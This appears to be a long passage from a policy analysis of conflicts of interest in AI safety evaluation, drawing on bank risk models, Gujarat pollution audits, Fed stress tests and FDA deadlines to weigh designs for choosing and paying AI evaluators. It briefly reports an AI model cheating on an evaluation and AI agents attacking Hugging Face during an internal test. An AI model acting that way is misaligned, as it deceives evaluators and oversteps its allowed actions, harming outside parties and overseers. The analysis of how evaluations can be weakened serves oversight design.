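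Developers could learn to satisfy some of these checks. A company might file dozens of objections before every test and use whichever one fits the result, or criticise a favourable score that no longer matters to it. A reproduction by an outsider using open data is harder to fake, and it also helps show whether the objection is true, while the timing of an objection is mainly a clue to motive.

### Why a self-interested objection can still be correct

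A test that checked for a function name nobody had asked for was flawed, even though OpenAI has an interest in higher scores. Developers also know their models better than anyone else and can pay engineers to check hundreds of tasks. Ignoring their criticism because they stand to gain would leave many real errors uncorrected.

Outsiders can learn more from a developer's objections if it contests results selectively. In the earlier example, a test flagged 18 models, nine correctly and nine by mistake. If developers contest all 18 results, outsiders learn nothing from an objection, because the chance that a contested result is wrong stays at 50 per cent. If they contest eight of the mistaken results and only two of the correct ones, that chance rises to 80 per cent. A developer's objections therefore deserve more consideration if it has previously accepted results that went against its interests.

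Even if every objection is correct, the opposite errors remain, such as the one dangerous model that the test missed in the same example. An audit can find such errors by checking a random sample of passes as well as failures. Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro did this, so it could report how often the tests accepted wrong solutions as well as how often they rejected correct ones. For a safety evaluation, this would mean re-examining some models that stayed below a threshold, which no developer has a financial reason to request.

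## What happened in other industries where a test decided revenue?

Large German banks have estimated the risk of their own loans, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In the United States, the Federal Reserve tests big banks itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Each of these results affects what a company earns. These industries keep better records than AI developers, so researchers could sometimes check the results against what really happened.

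### German banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could apply to use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

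The standard rules normally required €800,000 of capital for an unsecured loan of €10 million to a company, whatever the risk. A bank using its own model needed about €519,000 if it put the chance of default at 0.38 per cent, the median estimate, and €609,000 if it put the chance at 0.54 per cent.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied what the banks then reported. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. They could not switch all their loans at once, because the supervisor had to approve the models for each portfolio. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others, still waiting for approval, whose requirements did not. It reported default estimates for both.

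This made it possible to compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when one bank held the company's loan in a portfolio that had already switched and the other held it in a portfolio that was still waiting. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower, even though both banks were estimating the same thing, the chance that the company would default within a year.

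They were also too low compared with actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimate for loans under the new approach was 1.8 per cent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of them defaulted each year. An earlier version of the study, published by Behn and colleagues through the European Central Bank, put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For loans still under the standard rules, the banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

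The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the formula, a small cut in a low risk estimate reduces the capital requirement more than the same cut in a high one. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Among the quarter with the highest estimates, the default rate was about 1.2 times the reported figure. Behn and colleagues calculate that the 45 banks would have needed a further €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more, if the requirement had followed actual defaults. Less well-capitalised banks also estimated a lower default risk for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

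The underestimates came mainly from new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate did not change significantly. But by 2010, banks had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans granted in the year after the reform than on those granted in the year before. This did not require anyone to falsify a number. A loan officer might, for instance, have left out doubts about a company's managers, which a model can include but a supervisor can hardly check.

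An innocent explanation is also possible. Suppose three honest banks estimate a company's default risk at 1, 2 and 3 per cent, and the true risk is 2 per cent. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the official record contains its estimate of 1 per cent.

A bank that believed its low risk estimate should also have charged a low interest rate, but average rates were higher on loans under the new approach, at 8.8 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent. The difference remained when comparing loans to the same company in the same period. This suggests the banks knew these loans were riskier than they had reported. But the interest data cover only a small part of the sample, and the researchers had to infer the rates from other records.

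The supervisors approved each model, required three years of earlier use, and expected an annual check against real defaults. But they examined the models one at a time, which gave them fewer loans in which to spot a pattern, and they did not see the interest rates. The approved models were also slightly better at ranking borrowers by risk than the models still waiting for approval. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the probability of default for most of them, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking would have been satisfied.

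AI developers are in a similar position when they run the test that decides whether their own model needs more safeguards. As with the banks' new loans, bias could enter through many small, individually reasonable choices about tasks and elicitation. Evaluators could also look for evidence of what a developer believes when its own money is at stake, as the interest rate provided for the banks. If a company tells customers that a model can do weeks of expert laboratory planning but tells its safety committee that the model barely helps novices, it needs to explain the discrepancy.

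The statistical check is much harder to copy for AI. The researchers had about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and a default is a clear event that happens within a known period. If each AI model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, it would take about 3,000 model-years of use to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Developers' predictions about more frequent events, such as how many serious jailbreaks users will find in the first month, would be easier to score.

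### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Hiring outside evaluators may not give AI companies reliable evaluations. The Indian state of Gujarat had relied on outside auditors since 1996, and their reports were unreliable. A court-ordered scheme required highly polluting factories to have an annual audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

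The scheme had several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

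Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
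- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not withhold payment.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. A reading just inside the limit presumably attracts less suspicion than a very clean one.

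Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them, since auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

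The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a moderate difference given how much readings vary. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

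The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The largest reductions in pollution came at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was much more likely to penalise them severely. Duflo and colleagues found that it had threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of past cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. Owners therefore had little reason to spend money on filters when an honest report showed that their plant was slightly over the limit.

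The trial shows that the four changes together made reports more honest. It can't show how much each one contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The researchers looked for clues about the effect of each change.

| Part of the reform | Evidence about its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None. The researchers argue that without it, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor |
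| Flat fee from a central pool | None. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms with work under both sets of rules reported less honestly under the old ones |
| Repeat measurements | Tentative. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent re-check of one of their clients |
| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, relative to the earlier trend, but the researchers did not randomise who got the bonus |

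A government that copied only one part would therefore go beyond the evidence. Paying auditors more, for example, might achieve nothing if nobody checked their work, because they could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors.

A rough estimate puts the package's extra costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, though the researchers call these numbers far from definitive. Industry had challenged the original audit requirement in court, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports, and lost. The complaint was fair, since the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mainly as a formality.

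An AI developer that chooses its outside evaluators, pays them and decides what they may see has similar influence over them, and new AI audit laws will have to address this. The Gujarat scheme already had licences, rotation and penalties on paper, so those measures alone would probably not be enough for AI audits. Regulators could also check whether AI evaluators' results cluster just below developers' thresholds, though too few results have been published to show a clear pattern.

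Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they all took the same kinds of samples. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and they specialise in different ones. If only two are qualified for a particular test, a developer could build a relationship with both.

Repeating a test should be easier in one way for AI models than for factories, because a second evaluator can use exactly the same model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a gap between two AI results is harder to interpret. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap pointed to false reporting. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because one is better at eliciting the model's capabilities, as happened with GPT-4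 Turbo. Re-checks will be less useful for catching biased evaluators until the field agrees on standard methods.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

A public agency can avoid the conflict of interest by running the test itself, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does for the largest banks. Its stress tests use its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The projected fall in the bank's capital, plus a year of planned dividends, determines the size of its stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital equal to at least 2.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. A bank whose capital falls into this buffer faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

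A small difference in a bank's stress test result can greatly change how much capital it needs. If a bank has $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets, a projected fall in its capital ratio of 4 percentage points instead of 3 requires $10 billion more capital.

On 23 December 2024 the Fed said it would seek public comment on changes to its stress tests, including disclosure of its models. The next day the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio trade groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. American Banker's *Banks sue Fed over stress tests* reports that the groups said the planned changes would address "some if not all" of their concerns, but that they were suing to preserve their legal rights. Because trade groups brought the case, no single bank had to put its name on a lawsuit against its supervisor, which probably reduced the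 loss of trust that such a lawsuit causes.

The groups wanted the Fed to open the design of the tests to public comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024). They also asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for 2024, 2025 and 2026 unlawful, according to Van Voris and Levitt in *Bank groups sue Fed over stress tests, seeking transparency*. They did not ask the court to abolish the tests or the buffer. They sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to consult the public before making binding rules.

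The complaint had some force, because a bank that doesn't know why its requirement rose can't easily tell whether its loans became riskier or the Fed changed a model. In the lawsuit, which Banking Dive quotes, the groups said the secret models produced "vacillating and unexplained requirements" and made it harder for banks to plan their lending. Banks also stood to gain from lower requirements, but anyone can assess the argument about secrecy without settling their motives.

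The Fed had long kept parts of its models secret because banks could otherwise buy assets that the models wrongly treated as safe. The German study gives this concern some support. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would eliminate the problems they found, because banks would still adapt their behaviour to whatever rule applied.

In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years. If a bank's projected losses were 3 per cent one year and 5 per cent the next, its requirement would be based on 4 per cent. When the errors in the two tests are independent and of similar size, averaging reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. But if the bank's loans really have become riskier, it holds too little capital for another year.

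In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting comment on them and on the scenarios for the following year's test. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment*, the trade groups had asked the court for a ruling without a trial by the end of that month. The two proposals together offered the banks much of what they had sued for.

AI developers can make a similar complaint about the federal review of their models, since its benchmarks and threshold are classified. But disclosure is riskier for AI tests, because a developer that has the test questions can train on them, while a bank that knows a stress-test model still has to buy and sell assets to exploit it. An AI regulator could publish its methods, threshold and rules for handling uncertain results while keeping the questions secret.

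Stress tests have two advantages that AI evaluations mostly lack. The Fed repeats them regularly, so it can correct an error in a later test, whereas the developer of an open model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The consequences are also gradual, since a bank that does slightly worse stays open and needs only slightly more capital. A model just over a threshold may have to wait weeks for new safeguards while one just under it goes on sale, which gives developers a reason to contest even a small error.

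### Drug reviews with a deadline

The FDA has more power over a release than the Fed or any US evaluator of AI, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. By the early 1990s, companies and patients complained that reviews often took two years or more. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that the agency uses to hire reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. It now aims to meet its deadline for 90 per cent of applications, normally ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after a 60-day initial check.

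The applicant pays, as in Gujarat, but it can't choose a different regulator, and the fee doesn't depend on the decision. The agency still has a reason to care about speed, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years and missed deadlines could threaten part of the agency's budget.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals had become concentrated in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

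These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply a rate of about 10 per cent for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the data would be consistent with a rate from under 3 to about 36 per cent.

FDA officials objected to the study's data in a letter to the same journal and reported that their own analysis did not support the link. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

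Even if the pattern is real, haste may not be the only cause. Reviewers can approve a drug early if the evidence is clear, but a drug with doubtful evidence takes longer and is more likely to reach the deadline. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have more safety problems later even if nobody had rushed. Drugs approved soon after the deadline help separate the two explanations. If difficult drugs take longer, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many safety problems as those approved just before it, but if the deadline makes reviewers hurry, they should have fewer.

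Faster reviews also help patients who need the drugs, so a higher withdrawal rate would not by itself show that the deadlines do more harm than good. Showing that would require comparing the harm from unsafe drugs with the harm from waiting, and the 2008 study measured only safety problems.

AI evaluators face much shorter deadlines, such as the 30 days of early access in the US voluntary framework. They could feel the same pressure to finish, especially if the developer has already planned its launch. But the FDA reviews clinical trials that follow established methods and often take years, and doctors can report side effects for decades after approval. AI evaluators have less settled methods, and a newer model may replace the one they tested before anyone has collected a comparable safety record.

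If the FDA misses its deadline, the drug normally stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the US framework for AI, the developer can go ahead with the release after 30 days, even if the evaluators haven't finished.

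## Who should choose, pay and give access to evaluators?

Most outside evaluators of AI models need the developer's permission to examine a model, whereas an FDA reviewer doesn't need a drug company's permission to examine its drug. Some evaluators also rely on developers for fees or future work. This dependence can put pressure on evaluators even if nobody at the developer threatens them.

### Pressure without a threat

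Suppose an evaluation company earns $10 million a year, including $4 million from one developer. It finds that the developer's new model may be over a threshold, and believes that saying so bluntly would raise the chance of losing the contract next year from 10 to 30 per cent. A blunt report would then cost it $800,000 in expected revenue. This expected loss could influence the company's managers even if the developer has said nothing and doesn't intend to hold the report against them. They could avoid a blunt finding without falsifying anything, by running fewer tests or by writing that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability rather than that they couldn't rule it out.

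An evaluator that takes no fees has a similar problem, because it still needs the developer to give it access to the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He gave no example of an evaluator that had softened a result, and METR did publish its finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which OpenAI probably didn't welcome.

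Developers can also get lenient evaluations from honest evaluators by choosing those whose methods miss more. If three evaluators use methods that detect a dangerous ability 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time, hiring the third instead of the first raises the chance of a miss from 10 to 50 per cent. The same selection may have lowered the German banks' risk estimates.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers, which can be used to explore conflicts of interest. One comparison looks at an evaluator that charges for each submission, lets developers keep the best of several scores, and sells early access. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten submissions is on average nearly 8 points too high.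 Developers with bigger budgets can buy more attempts, and investors may then mistake their higher scores for better quality.

The comparison used a small sample, and the effect on market concentration reversed when fixed rules made the strategic decisions instead of language models. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether paid submissions help the largest developers. The simulation also covers only public leaderboards, not the internal tests that decide whether a company releases a model. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and the one about paid submissions still needs a larger test.

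### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on requests kept them from running large evaluations before launch.

These limits tend to make a model look safer. Suppose a cyber evaluation has 200 tasks, each needing 50 attempts of about 100 requests, or a million requests in all. If the tester's share of the connection is 20,000 requests a day, the evaluation takes 50 days. A tester with five days can make only five attempts at each task. If the model succeeds at an attack 5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance that every attempt fails is 8 per cent with 50 attempts and 77 per cent with five. A tester limited to five attempts would probably report, truthfully, that the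 model never managed the attack.

Axios doesn't name the testers who complained about time or the developers they were testing for, so it isn't clear how common the problem is. Developers may have ordinary reasons for the limits, such as a shortage of computing power or a launch date that leaves little time after training ends. Chan thinks the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from testing being voluntary.

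Evaluators' costs are rising as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a customer had asked for a harder version of a well-known cyber benchmark, one in which models must exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each vulnerability, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20 per cent of the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. A small evaluator could hardly pay for that without a large customer, and the obvious large customers are the developers.

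### How the UK institute lost access

More funding does not guarantee access. The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI, but in September 2026 it did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model, and that people in the UK feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. Anthropic gave no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

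On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in limiting the release of GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

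The case shows that the institute depends on permission to test models, and that a foreign government can influence whether it gets that permission. These reports don't establish that either company was trying to avoid scrutiny. A developer might be glad to have one fewer tester, but it would also have good reason to comply with a request from a government that had shut down two models in June. If the policy covers every new model, it may also explain why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1, though neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed that in these reports.

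The US government reportedly wanted to make sure that American models were secure before other countries received them, which is a reasonable concern about a model with strong hacking abilities. But if the American review lasts until just before the launch, the British testers have no time left. Losing a second tester matters even if the first is good. If each misses a dangerous ability 30 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. The British government played down the effect and said that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

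### Seven arrangements compared

The table covers three state laws, the White House accord and three other designs. Only the common fund is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sees the report? | Who can dismiss the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Not specified, so presumably the developer |
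| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a state-designated evaluator | The developer may pay, at market rates | Not specified for individual assessments | Presumably the developer; the state can also withdraw the designation |
| California AB 1405 | The developer, from a state register | Normally the developer | The developer | Presumably the developer; the state can also remove an auditor from the register |
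| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board | Presumably the developer |
| Evaluators embedded in a company | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | The developer |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, which decides what to publish | The government; a developer can also refuse access if testing is voluntary |
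| Common fund with random assignment | A lottery among qualified evaluators | All developers, through a levy | The regulator and the developer, at the same time | The fund's managers, for stated reasons |

### Illinois

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the state Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

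The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence by barring fees that depend on the audit's result and barring the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it. The engrossed text predates the signing, and the final law may differ in details.

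These rules remove the crudest financial pressure and, once the audit has begun, much of the pressure over access. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can presumably replace it the next year. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to stay for five years could lose $8 million in future fees after its first report. The audit provisions don't limit how long an auditor can stay, although even Gujarat's unreliable old scheme did. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether it would rule out an auditor that also sells consulting services to the developer.

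Publication gives the auditor some protection. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If the developer then replaces a critical auditor, outsiders can see that the replacement followed the criticism. But the developer makes the redactions and may black out trade secrets and details that affect security, apparently even in the copy that the Attorney General requests. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some of them.

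The audit also covers only whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor could report that a company ignored a threshold, but it has no power to hold back a model. If a developer released a new model every two months, a yearly audit might look at six releases after they had all happened. The independence rules apply only to this auditor. A developer that hires outside evaluators to test a model for biological risks before launch must disclose how far they were involved, but it can choose and pay them as it likes.

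### California

California passed two laws that regulate evaluators but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. They must reach their conclusions free of the company's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example because of a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

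An evaluator that could lose its designation has a reason not to be too lenient. An organisation that earns $4 million from one developer and $6 million from others could lose all $10 million if the state revoked its designation over a dishonest report. This deterrent works only if the state finds out about the dishonesty, and SB 813 doesn't require the organisations to send individual assessments to the agency. They send it an annual report on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding.

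One earlier draft of SB 813 made certification a defence against lawsuits over harm, and a later draft required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for an assessment, but those that do have less reason to seek the most lenient assessor.

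AI companies could also influence the agency itself. It must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the tests work and may notice when a rival proposes a rule that would help only that rival. But all the companies would benefit from easy criteria, so competition between them doesn't protect the agency if they all ask for easier ones.

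AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work or taking on a client if the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though an ordinary fee doesn't count as impairing it. It also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct to the state. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but must first give it notice and a chance to respond.

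An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after finishing an audit. The final law only forbids them to look for or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the client afterward can therefore still have a reason to please it. AI companies can presumably pay much more than most evaluators can, so the prospect of a job could influence auditors more than the audit fee does.

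The auditor must list any gaps in the access it got, so its report would show the kind of restrictions that testers described to Axios. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it or pass it on, so a developer could withhold an unfavorable audit.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a more basic objection. According to Citizen Portal, she told a committee that AB 1405, as then drafted, was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Bennett had a point, even though the chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Evaluators have started to propose standards themselves. Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator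 Forum in 2025, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their internal controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must also make sure that problems get fixed. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves.

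Reporting to the board removes one kind of pressure, because the managers whose launch would be delayed are no longer the only people who see a bad finding. The directors still have to consider revenue and share price, and nobody outside the company has a right to see the report. Crowell & Moring notes that President Trump called the arrangement self-policing. Several large developers are looking for the same few experts before the end-of-December deadline, so they may hire firms that know more about corporate controls than about AI.

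Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, work inside a company, with access closer to that of its staff. This addresses the complaint that evaluators get days instead of weeks, and it lets them watch a model during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a check just before the public release comes too late, because a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

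But an embedded evaluator also has more to lose than an outside tester, who misses one model if access ends. An embedded team could lose months of work and access to every later model. Its members also get to know the people whose work they criticise. The developer invited them and can presumably ask them to leave. If they get less access than employees, as thezvi found at Anthropic, they can only ask for more or complain publicly, because they have no legal right to it.

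The right to publish matters as much as access. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. A contract could instead let the evaluator publish its overall conclusion without approval and let the developer remove only specific secrets. The developer could still end the arrangement early, but the evaluator could say so publicly.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so a developer can't reward or punish them with fees. Institutes can also work with classified information that a private evaluator might never see. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to insist on testing a model, but the American and British institutes need the developer's agreement.

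An institute's own government can also put pressure on it. Ministers might want a good result for a national company or a bad one for a company that has annoyed them. They can cut the institute's budget or replace its head without mentioning any test. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding for political reasons, but outsiders couldn't easily tell, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research and the federal review is secret.

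On 9 September, a group of organisations asked President Trump to publish the review framework and develop it openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing the framework would let developers and the public check whether the government had treated companies alike. It wouldn't protect the testers' jobs, but a law could do that by giving the head of the institute a fixed term and requiring the government to give reasons for a dismissal.

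### A common fund with random assignment

Under the last design, every large developer pays into a fund, and the fund's managers draw an evaluator by lot for each model. An evaluator's chance of getting the next job then doesn't depend on its previous report, so the $800,000 loss in the first example disappears. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for this approach, though it tested the lottery and the fund only together with re-checks and bonuses.

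A small levy on developers' revenue should raise enough money. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise about $68 million a year from that company alone, nearly seven times CAISI's budget. A levy is better than a fee for each test, because a developer can't save money by submitting fewer models and an evaluator doesn't earn more by allowing repeated attempts. But evaluators would also need a legal right of access. Without one, a developer that was assigned a strict evaluator could give it a slow connection.

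Developers could no longer gain by pleasing one evaluator, but they could try to influence the people who decide which evaluators are qualified. Suppose eight evaluators are on the list. Two of them detect a dangerous ability 90 per cent of the time, four detect it 70 per cent of the time and two detect it only 50 per cent of the time. An evaluator drawn at random would miss the ability 30 per cent of the time. If developers get the two best evaluators removed from the list by persuading those people that they are unreliable, the figure rises to 37 per cent for every model tested from then on, even though the draw is still random.

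The managers would therefore need as much protection as the evaluators. A law could keep developers' employees off the board, make the managers publish their reasons for adding or removing an evaluator, and let a removed evaluator appeal. An independent body could also retest a sample of models, which would show whether the remaining evaluators were missing problems. The largest developers would still pay most of the levy and could lobby to abolish it.

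The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. If only three of the eight can test for biological risks and one of those has a consulting contract with the developer, the lottery has only two candidates. Five developers that each release a model every two months need 30 tests a year, but two teams that spend four weeks on each test can do only 26. The fund would then have to shorten the tests or make some launches wait, and developers would be right to complain about a delay that had nothing to do with their models.

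Strict independence rules make the shortage worse at first, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have presumably worked for a company that builds one. California compromises by barring former employees from auditing their old work for 12 months. It also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules, which should bring more firms into the market for checking a company's controls. Few accountants, however, can judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. For those tests, a fund could pay newer teams to repeat the work of experienced ones on the same model. The second result would check the first, and after a few rounds the lottery would have more teams to draw from.

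## How should thresholds, deadlines and appeals be written?

Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer works under rules about how long a review may take, what follows from a bad result, and who hears an objection. These rules affect whether the developer gains by contesting a result. Under the condition used earlier, p × m × s × R × T > c + L, it gains if the chance of success (p) times the profit lost by waiting (m × s × R × T) exceeds the direct cost (c) plus the cost of lost trust (L). The hypothetical developer loses $125 million in profit for each of the T weeks it waits.

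The table shows which part of the calculation each design changes and whether anyone had used it on frontier AI by December 2026.

| Design | What it changes | Used on frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | Shortens T | Yes, voluntarily |
| Time limit on review | Caps T | Yes, in the voluntary US framework |
| Limited release | Cuts the profit lost per week | Yes, for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 |
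| Assumptions published and reviewed before the test | Lowers p for weak objections | No, only proposed |
| Notice before a threshold is loosened | Lowers p for last-minute rewriting | No; California requires publication only afterwards |
| Clear legal power to restrict a model | Lowers p for challenges to authority | In force in the EU; only proposed in Congress |
| Written findings | Raises p for good objections and lowers it for bad ones | Only proposed in Congress |
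| Independent re-test | The same | Informally, for Fable 5's safeguards |
| Fast appeal | Shortens T when the result was mistaken | No, only proposed |
| Same rule for every developer | Cuts losses to rivals | Partly, in the EU and some US states |
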